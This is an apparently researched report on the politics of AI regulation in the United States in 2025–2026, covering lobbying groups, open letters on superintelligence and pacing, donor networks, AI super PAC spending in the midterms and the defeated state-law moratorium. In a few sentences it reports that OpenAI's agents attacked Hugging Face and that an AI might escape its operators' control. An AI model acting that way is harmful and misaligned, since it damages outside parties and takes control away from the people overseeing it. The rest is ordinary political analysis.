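The groups hire people whom legislators already know. ARI's in-house lobbyist in 2024 was Douglass Calidas, who had been chief of staff to Amy Klobuchar and counsel to Joe Manchin, then a Democrat, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION*. Another ProPublica page lists Patrick Hayes, Manchin's former chief of staff, among ARI's outside lobbyists. Steinhauser managed Texas Republican John Cornyn's 2014 Senate campaign. To some extent, then, different groups specialize in different parties.

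They also vary the message. Peyton Hornberger, who runs communications for the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that the concerns of AI skeptics fall into "two big buckets," one for acute harms and the other for existential threats and long-term risks. She said much of the current state legislation dealt with immediate harms such as chatbots that exploit children. A parent in Texas who is worried about those chatbots can therefore support the Alliance without thinking about loss of control.

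#### A campaign in three Republican states

Encode and the Secure AI Project followed much the same sequence in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. They registered lobbyists, and then a Republican legislator introduced a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety plans. In Nebraska they hired the same law firm within days of each other in early January 2026, and the bill was introduced on January 15. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of State Representative Doug Fiefia days before he introduced his bill. It also commissioned a poll, which found broad support for the bill, and texted the results to voters, urging them to contact their representatives. In Tennessee the two groups campaigned under the name Tennesseans for AI Safety.

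The Washington Examiner presented this as evidence that groups with ties to the left were dividing Trump and Republican states. The timing suggests that the groups helped plan the bills, but it doesn't show that they changed any sponsor's mind. A group that wants a bill would normally hire lobbyists before the bill is introduced and donate to a legislator who already agreed. The Secure AI Project said that officials had initiated much of their contact with it. Both groups described their work as bipartisan.

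Some critics objected to the bills' content, arguing that rigid safety plans would place technical burdens on developers and that different rules in each state would create uncertainty for business.

#### Pairs, fellows and private meetings

Groups often feature a Republican and a Democrat together at events. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) gave matching awards to Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal at a gala it held with the Future of Life Institute. The federation wrote that the senators had different politics but had reached the "same conclusion," that Congress had to act. They do not necessarily agree on what Congress should do. Most of the work the federation credited them with concerned state laws, copyright and children. The work closest to the two risks was Blumenthal's bill for a federal program to evaluate AI risks and Blackburn's proposal that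 companies assess the risks of their systems.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy has funded, recruits experts in AI or biosecurity and supports them through fellowships in congressional offices and federal agencies. This gives members of Congress advisers they could not otherwise afford, and donors some influence over which experts are available.

MIRI has relied more on direct argument. Greg Casar, who co-sponsored the superintelligence ban, came to worry about extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, according to *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and favors stricter AI rules. It also quotes Soares on a meeting he arranged with one representative in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. As more members heard about the meeting,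 at least six came and asked how much time was left and what they should do. They were not a random sample of Congress, but they asked about the danger itself rather than a related issue.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published the most politically varied of the joint letters on October 22, 2025. Its signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was also "strong public buy-in."

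The letter's signers on the right included Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. Other signers included Prince Harry, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 names. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organization, reported on the letter for its readers.

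Such different people could sign partly because the demand is so short. A preamble, copied in *Statement on Superintelligence*, lists concerns that include economic obsolescence, lost freedom and dignity, loss of control, national security and extinction. A signer could care about only one of them. The first condition also covers loss of control, but neither the list nor the demand mentions biological weapons.

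The organizers also did not say who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus, or whether public buy-in meant a poll, an election or a vote in Congress. They proposed no penalty and no way to stop a developer in another country. The definition of the AI to be prohibited also varies. The preamble refers to AI that significantly outperforms people on "essentially all cognitive tasks," while the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only "most cognitive tasks."

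Some signers did not consider it a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures." In his view, engineers could end the prohibition by solving the safety problem, provided the public agreed. Signers with religious objections to superintelligence might want the prohibition to continue even then.

In a poll the institute released with the letter, 64% of Americans said developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." That claim goes further than the poll, because people who didn't support the status quo may want modest rules or have no opinion.

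### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter that the nonprofits Encode and Guidelight AI Standards had helped organize. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it.

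The signers warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, in which case progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." They wrote that society might then need to buy time, but that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, described the letter as a call to do so.

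Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows alone loses customers to the others, so each keeps going.

Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Mowshowitz reproduced the text and many reactions in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, which includes a tally by the researcher Andrew Trask from the evening of publication.

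| Company | Signers | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Many employees may never have seen the letter or may have feared for their jobs, so the low shares do not mean that most disagreed with it. Anthropic's employees were heavily overrepresented among the signatories, and Musk's AI company was the most noticeable absence.

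Like the 2025 statement, the letter gained signers by leaving things out. The signers did not mention extinction or biological weapons, or say how fast would be too fast, who would decide, or what their own employers would do in the meantime. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague." Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser now at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao signed because he thought survival required companies to coordinate and slow down.

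Soares criticized the letter clause by clause. He argued that readers would take "address emerging risks" to mean that companies needed time to stop incidents like the one at Hugging Face, while some signers meant machines that might replace humanity. He also doubted that "security measures" would work against an AI system that could improve itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought it was the right choice, because a blunter letter would have lost many important signers.

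A member of Congress from either party who repeats the letter's warning can cite the people who build the technology instead of an advocacy group. However, the signers' request allows both a Republican who wants a testing agreement with China and a Democrat who wants a moratorium to claim their support.

### Does the movement depend on a few donors?

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told the newspaper that the fellows could steer Congress toward focusing on distant dangers and adopting licensing rules that would favor the largest developers. They also criticized effective altruism, the movement from which Open Philanthropy grew. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* explains that followers of the movement use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good with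 their money and time. The movement's main causes are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophes, including those that AI might cause.

By 2026 the argument had spread well beyond Washington. In *The Machine That Decides What You Know*, Jill Glasspool Malone and Malone told readers on the populist right that a small network of billionaires and foundations was behind the campaign to regulate AI. They compared the campaign's reasoning to Dick Cheney's reported view that the government should treat a 1% chance of a terrorist catastrophe as a certainty. Their point was that such reasoning can justify almost any use of power if the imagined disaster is large enough.

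The Stanford Review alleged a premeditated effort to exploit the Hugging Face attack, "Pacing the Frontier" and Coxon's resignation. It linked Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through past jobs, conference talks and donations. These links are evidence that the people know one another, but people who have worried about AI for ten years would probably share employers and donors whether or not they planned a campaign. The newspaper also wrote that Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, leads the Future of Life Institute. He co-founded it, but by May 2026 Anthony Aguirre was its president and chief executive.

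Defenders reply that members of Congress choose and supervise the fellows in their offices. They also point out that industry funds fellows too. Politico reported in December 2023 that companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to fund AI fellows in the Senate through a science association. Defenders add that the money from Omidyar and Buterin is separate from Moskovitz's, and that a donor's motives don't determine whether an AI model can help someone make a virus.

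The dependence can still weaken the movement. In *The Flood*, Leicht supports spending on AI safety but argues that a handful of organizations, most of them committed to the same tactical approach, dominate the work in Washington. He expects employees of AI companies to become rich when their employers go public, and warns that their donations could overload those few groups and provoke a backlash.

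Secrecy about donors is another problem. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized Public First Action for passing on at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors while campaigning for AI companies to be more open. The same criticism could be made of ARI and the Secure AI Project.

The donors could also make the cause more partisan. Moskovitz is a major Democratic donor, and the Washington Examiner quoted a conservative researcher who urged skepticism of conservative groups that move left as they receive left-wing money. A Republican voter who knows little about frontier AI could take such funding as a sign that AI safety is a Democratic cause, even when a Republican wrote the bill. Groups that hope to reach conservatives therefore have practical as well as ethical reasons to find other donors and name them.

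### Does safety advocacy serve Anthropic?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get rules that would hurt startups. He was alleging regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation for its own benefit. The mechanism is plausible because a law that cost every developer $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 10% from one with $50 million.

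Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exemptions for small companies, including in SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His reply answers the charge fairly well for new startups, but less well for rivals just above the revenue threshold or smaller companies that expect to cross it.

Critics can also cite personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic, is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Some of Anthropic's requests would also clearly help its business. Willison reports that it wanted the government to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which competitors train their models on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic gave security reasons and said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

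The accusation fits some groups better than others. Encode and the Secure AI Project want a law requiring safety plans of a kind Anthropic already publishes, which would burden it little. MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI want to outlaw the product Anthropic is trying to build.

Another reply, from Mowshowitz, is that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their staff from talking publicly about extinction, which he says a company using the danger as marketing would not do. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a company might want publicity for the danger while controlling what is said about it.

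Events in 2026 also complicated Sacks's account. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's newest models offline for several weeks, so the company evidently did not control its regulators. Later in the year Anthropic halted development of its most advanced models, which put its revenue at risk. Neither event rules out self-interest, since a company can try to capture a regulator and fail, and a leading company that stops first may hope a general slowdown will preserve its lead.

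Antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors, will provide a more concrete test. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's lobbyists sought antitrust protection for companies that share information with rivals. Congress could protect the exchange of safety test results without much danger to competition. Controlling the pace of frontier AI development would require broader protection, because companies might have to agree on when to train or release their models. Such an agreement could also protect the largest developers from newcomers.

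## What did AI super PACs do in the 2026 elections?

AI executives, investors and safety donors also tried to influence who sits in Congress. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White (cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan 2026). Most of the money went to primaries and to seats that one party was almost certain to win, and many of the ads did not mention AI.

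### Two networks, each with an arm for each party

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants Congress to pass a national framework for AI that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has billions of dollars in AI companies, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also donated.

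Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said it wanted "a smart national regulatory framework for AI" that would create jobs, protect consumers and help the United States stay ahead of China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). That description does not specify what the law would require of frontier AI developers.

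Public First began a few months later as a counterweight. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it to support candidates who want stricter AI rules. Both networks have a super PAC for each party and a 501(c)(4) group.

| Network | Super PAC for Democrats | Super PAC for Republicans | 501(c)(4) group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big | American Mission | Build American AI |
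| Public First | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Defending Our Values PAC | Public First Action |

This structure lets the same donors support candidates who campaign against each other's parties. Think Big ran an online ad saying voters could trust Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA," while another online ad promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior." *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a study of more than 300 online video campaigns, found both ads. American Mission, Think Big's sister committee, paid to air an ad in Texas that also called Gober a "MAGA warrior."

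The White House disliked Leading the Future's support for Democrats, according to an NBC News report cited in Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* In March 2026, Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to Trump, announced a rival group, Innovation Council Action, with a claimed $100 million to promote the president's AI agenda. Nearly three months later, Transformer found no record of the group spending anything on elections.

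Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised by the summer, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, but it stipulated that nobody could use its gifts to influence federal elections. Calling Public First Anthropic's super PAC, as people often do, is therefore not quite accurate. The nonprofit can spend Anthropic's money on polls, lobbying and general advocacy and pass other donors' money to the super PACs, so Anthropic's gifts probably help the election effort indirectly. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei also gave the network $1 million himself. White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic."

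Other committees were smaller or more specialized. Meta announced $45 million for its American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for a California committee, both aimed at state politics. An independent tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists both as dormant and reports that Meta spent $1.9 million, through Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the group was campaigning against industry-backed candidates of both parties. Building the Future, a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, appeared in the last weeks before the election.

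### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. His platform addressed loss of control directly, calling for mandatory reporting and independent safety tests for frontier models, and for contingency plans that might include a kill switch if AI development turned catastrophic.

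Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores in November 2025, when he was far from the favorite. He was the only candidate it opposed in the whole election. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* compares this to the decision by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, to spend more than $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown lost, and other politicians could conclude that opposing the industry was dangerous. Such a campaign can succeed without changing any voter's mind about crypto or AI, as long as it deters legislators elsewhere from writing bills.

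#### What the ads said

The first ad against Bores criticized him for wanting to regulate AI at the state level (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The second was about immigration. Bores had worked for Palantir, which supplies technology to the federal immigration agency, ICE. The ad claimed that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations." Think Big had spent nearly $120,000 on the first ad and $326,000 on the second by January, when Bores's lawyers called the claims "false and defamatory" and demanded that the group stop (City & State 2026).

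Current and former Palantir employees told *Fast Company* that the ad was highly deceptive because the company had been much less involved with ICE when Bores worked there. One of them added that viewers who disliked Palantir would not suspect that people with an interest in the company were paying for it, according to Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’*.

#### What each side spent

Published totals for the race range from $21 million to $27 million, mainly because they include different groups. Sledge, using Federal Election Commission (FEC) records, found that the two big networks spent $21.3 million. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million of that, leaving $13.2 million for Public First. Transformer reports that more than $13 million came from Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC. Two other groups also spent money on Bores's behalf. You Can Push Back had funding from the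 crypto executive Chris Larsen, and DREAM NYC had backing from AI workers and people with links to effective altruism.

| Group | Position | Amount (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against Bores | $8.1 |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For Bores | $13.2 |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.3 |
| DREAM NYC | For Bores | $2.5 |
| Total | | $27.1 |

Bloomberg, as carried by NDTV Profit, reported $8 million in spending against Bores and $15 million for him. The $8 million matches the filings, but the $15 million is almost $2 million more than Public First's share of Sledge's total, perhaps because it includes costs that the group did not have to report as spending for a candidate. National totals also differ. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Their combined total of more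 than $117 million is far higher than the $79 million White counted in congressional races. The groups' figures may include state elections, overhead and general advertising about AI.

#### Did the money decide the race?

Micah Lasher, a state assemblyman who had once worked for Nadler, won on June 23 with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. The industry's spending does not clearly explain the result, since Bores's allies outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. Lasher also had the support of Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, and at least $10 million in backing from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bloomberg's money and Leading the Future's together roughly equaled the spending by Bores's allies.

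The attacks may have helped Bores by making him famous. Bettors on the prediction market Kalshi put his chance of winning at 10% in November and 31% the day before the vote, and some polls in May had him ahead. His own hard campaigning and his allies' ads could also explain these changes, so they don't prove that the attacks backfired. Much of his allies' money came late. An interim count in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows only $3 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC, less than a quarter of its final spending.

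The result was also a poor test of whether Democrats care about AI safety. Lasher made AI less central to his campaign, but he supported a national moratorium on data center construction and promised to limit the government's use of AI for surveillance. According to Fortune (2026), he told "the two big AI companies" in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either "when it comes to protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment." All three concerns would apply even if AI could not escape its operators' control or help anyone build a pathogen.

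#### The donors' retreat

OpenAI employees objected strongly to Brockman's donations, and some had given money to Bores. Transformer's interim count lists 21 contributions from OpenAI staff totaling $57,500, and 56 from Anthropic staff totaling $186,000. In September Brockman abandoned a planned second gift of $25 million. He wrote in an internal message that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction, according to a New York Times report quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. In the lines the Times published, he did not say he had changed his mind about AI policy.

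Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said through a spokesman in October that he would not give again. The same month, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had plenty of money, but its claim to represent both parties was weaker.

### Other races

In March, a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina against Nida Allam, a progressive challenger, so safety donors did not simply support the candidate furthest to the left. Bloomberg called Foushee's win narrow, although Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler wrote in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she "sailed" to victory. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, which gives her influence over legislation regardless of how far left she is. After the midterms, she promised to regulate chatbots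 and to demand "federal transparency, accountability, and technical standards for generative AI." Those standards could create new duties for frontier developers, but her statement did not name biological misuse or loss of control.

Public First also helped two legislators who had written state AI laws and are now going to Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had the closer connection to catastrophic risk because his law covers both biological misuse and loss of control. Public First sent $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Manny Rutinel made his work on Colorado's AI rules central to his House campaign, but the state's 2024 law was mainly meant to prevent discrimination by systems that help make decisions such as hiring, so his victory is weaker evidence than Wiener's of support for action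 on catastrophic risk.

Public First had less success with Republicans. In July its nonprofit announced a $15 million project to increase conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Several Republicans it supported lost in November. One who won was Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who had introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Of the Republicans it supported, she had the clearest record on AI and weapons of mass destruction, though not on biological weapons.

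The industry's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million to support Senator Darline Graham, a Republican (and a different politician from Lindsey Graham, who proposed AI licenses in 2023). Bloomberg put the figure at "more than" $4.1 million. Darline Graham received 46.5% of the vote and lost to Democrat Annie Andrews in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

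Andrews had called her opponent "Data Center Darline," which suggests that voters heard about AI in that race, but the nickname referred to building data centers and the local costs. A national swing to the Democrats could also explain much of the result, since they won Senate seats in Texas and Kansas on the same day. Sherrod Brown, whose 2024 defeat had been the model for the attack on Bores, returned to the Senate after campaigning partly on unease about data centers in Ohio.

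In the Florida governor's race, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won. He then endorsed state AI regulations that the super PAC's donors oppose.

### How often did the ads mention either risk?

None of the ads that reporters quoted from Texas, Utah and New York mentions biological weapons or loss of control. Those ads are not a random sample, and finding the exact share that mention these risks would require transcribing every television, online and mailed ad and coding it by subject. But the omission fits the networks' known tactics. Leading the Future copied the crypto industry's approach of talking about whatever was likely to appeal to voters, including immigration and economic opportunity, even if that meant leaving out AI.

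Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, defended this as a way of being "helpful in a campaign rather than talking about their own issue all the time." Super PACs have done the same for years, because a donor who wants a grateful ally in Congress benefits most from the ad that wins the election. The Gober ad came closest to AI policy when it praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China."

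Public First had less reason to avoid the subject of AI, because most voters in both parties wanted more regulation. Yet Texas Public Radio's *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026) found that groups on both sides hid their connections behind generic names and ran ads that did not mention AI. In Illinois, fliers and television ads from AI and crypto committees only occasionally referred to their industries, according to Fortune (2026). Both networks may have thought that messages about Trump or immigration would be more effective, because so few voters put AI among their top two issues.

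Voters therefore learned little about biological misuse or loss of control from tens of millions of dollars of advertising, and a candidate who won with AI money cannot claim a mandate to act on either risk. Bores is a partial exception because he put AI safety at the center of his campaign, but even he summarized his cause as protecting "our jobs, our kids' minds, and our security."

### Why win rates mislead

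The Leading the Future and Public First networks both claimed success after the midterms. Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 (85%) won. Public First supported 17, of whom 10 (59%) won. The gap doesn't show that Leading the Future was better at winning elections or that voters preferred its candidates, because the networks chose different kinds of races.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning before it spent anything, and that the other eight each had a 40% chance. The expected number of winners would be:

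**40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.40 = 38 + 3.2 ≈ 41**

The chances are invented, but they show that a group could match Leading the Future's record even if its money had no effect. White's tracker, published by Citation Needed, records whether the industry achieved its goal, which Citation Needed defines as a supported candidate winning or an opposed one losing. Bores's defeat counts as a success under that definition, regardless of what caused it.

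By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's analysis. The New York Times found that the networks had spent a combined $52.6 million on safe seats by September. A safe seat can still have a competitive primary, as New York's 12th did, so not all of this money went to certain winners. The Times also found that the four main super PACs had spent $28 million on 21 Democrats and nearly $19 million on 30 Republicans. Leading the Future said it focused on primaries because candidates are less well known then and still forming their views on AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a critic of the super PACs, gave Sledge a different explanation for the small sums in the fall, saying AI companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and AI that might take their jobs.

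Public First's lower win rate partly reflects harder races and a bad year for Republicans. By the morning after the vote, with Alaska still uncalled, Democrats had won at least 54 Senate seats and 228 House seats, according to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*. In the closest races, most Republicans with support from either AI network lost. American Mission spent more than $500,000 each supporting Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost to Democrats. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against Flint, but the effect of its ads is hard to separate from the swing against his party. The group also spent over $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, who lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres.

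The 41 wins are also a provisional count from the week of the election. Two of Leading the Future's races had no declared winner then, including the close Senate contest in Mississippi, where it supported Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith. If both of its candidates won, the total would rise to 43 of 48, or 90%, but the rate would still depend mostly on how many near-certain winners the network chose.

### Hidden vendors and unnamed donors

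Voters could more easily learn who funded Leading the Future than who received its money. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter election finance rules, filed a complaint with the FEC against American Mission and Think Big. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that each had sent more than 90% of its spending that year, over $10 million in total, to one of two Delaware companies. Both companies had the same registration date and listed mail centers as their addresses.

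A super PAC normally lists the firms that make its ads or send its text messages. If it lists only a company set up to pass the money on, the public can't see who did the work or check whether the same consultants work for a candidate, which might be evidence of illegal coordination. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* argues that two companies used by AI super PACs did not appear to be genuine commercial vendors operating independently of the super PACs they served. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that by October Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that it did not answer The Intercept's request for comment. The center's complaint remains an allegation, and campaigns may have ordinary reasons for using a single company to manage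 their contractors.

Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, has received $30 million from undisclosed sources, according to the tracker that follows Meta's committees. Filings do name some donors to its super PACs, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000, told Transformer that passing money through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard." The practice is standard in US politics, but voters can't judge donors' interests without knowing who the donors are.

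### Pledges to refuse the money

Some Democrats treated AI money as a political liability. Greg Casar urged his party to reject donations from AI billionaires and wrote that progressives had tried to make Leading the Future "as toxic as AIPAC," the pro-Israel lobbying group. The QuitGPT campaign, which had urged people to boycott ChatGPT, brought together more than 50 organizations to ask politicians for a pledge to reject Leading the Future. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* describes the pledge and accuses the super PAC of seeking mass surveillance, job losses and legal immunity for AI companies. WIRED reported in August 2026 that candidates also had an "AI Pact."

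A super PAC may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them, so a candidate who signs a pledge of this kind has no donation to return and can't block ads run on her behalf. She can only denounce the help and ask the group to stop. QuitGPT's pledge also names only one network, so a candidate who signs it can remain on good terms with Public First.

### What the donors may get in return

It is too early to know how the winners will vote. McAdams was among the candidates Leading the Future helped most, but after winning he called for "federal guardrails to make sure this technology happens carefully and transparently" and said that AI might cure cancer "but it could also destroy our kids." Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom the network supported with nearly $600,000, emphasized American innovation and competitiveness. Neither position is surprising for a moderate Democrat, and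 both men might have held the same views without the money.

Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters far more than the industry's campaign money, according to NDTV Profit. Casar and others on the left have already treated the midterms as a mandate to regulate the industry. But members who fear voters' anger about data centers or chatbots can satisfy them with a bill on those issues that doesn't regulate frontier AI.

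The industry also needs fewer allies than its opponents do, because a filibuster or a veto is enough to stop a bill. Hunt said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and that supporters of regulation should therefore build a broad coalition. With 54 seats, Democrats would need at least six Republican votes.

Industry donors also gave $104,434 directly to Tom Cotton, who sponsored the DNA screening bill, and $112,750 to Jon Ossoff, who attacked technology executives in his victory speech, according to Citation Needed's records. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, several times as much as the two AI networks combined, and Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Most of that money was not given specifically because of AI, but the recipients will know who their donors are when an AI bill comes up.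 Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million in the bank and says it will spend again in 2028.

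## How did left and right combine to protect state AI laws?

The donors to Leading the Future want a national AI law that would override state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states for ten years from enforcing their AI laws, without putting federal rules in their place. Republican governors, Democrats, populists and bereaved parents defeated the attempt. States then passed the first US laws aimed at both biological misuse and loss of control, although few of the people who had defended the states' power to regulate AI had mentioned either danger.

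### A moratorium inside the budget bill

The House approved the moratorium on May 22, 2025, as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, the budget measure containing most of Trump's domestic agenda. State legislatures then had more than 1,000 AI bills pending, according to Goodwin (2025). That number supported the complaint that developers would face different rules in every state.

The House passed the bill 215–214, but the vote is poor evidence of what members thought about AI because they were also voting on taxes, welfare and the border. Woolf reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene voted yes and later told reporters she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill. She said she would have voted no if she had known, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

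The moratorium needed a link to federal spending to stay in a budget bill in the Senate. On June 5, Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee released a version that tied it to $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. This gave Republicans a new reason to object. Some already thought their states had valuable AI laws, and now popular internet grants were at risk too (Axios (2025)).

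Opponents organized through letters. California Democrats in the House wrote to Senate leaders on the day Cruz's committee released its text (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). State legislators sent their own letter, signed by 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. They argued that a ten-year freeze would cut short the states' debate over AI and keep legislators from responding to new problems.

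The most damaging letter for Cruz came from 17 Republican governors on June 27, 2025. The governors wanted to keep laws such as Arkansas's protections against unauthorized use of a person's likeness and against sexually explicit AI images of real people, and a Utah rule requiring companies to disclose when a customer is dealing with AI. They complained that Congress would suspend such laws while everyone waited for "as-yet-unwritten regulations." In response to the argument about China, they agreed that AI was the next front in industrial competition but refused to sacrifice "the health, safety, and prosperity" of Americans to it.

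### The Cruz–Blackburn deal

Democrats and the independents who sit with them had 47 Senate seats, so they needed only four Republicans to remove Cruz's moratorium. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already rebelled, so both sides especially wanted the vote of Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee has a large music industry.

She and Cruz reached a compromise over the last weekend of June. It would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy. Cruz said the deal protected children and the rights of creative artists, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" (Sentinel Colorado).

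Blackburn withdrew on the night of June 30, after Steve Bannon and others protested to her office. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her as saying that the new language could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She wanted Congress to pass its own laws on children's online safety and privacy first, and said those laws should override state ones, so she did not reject preemption in principle.

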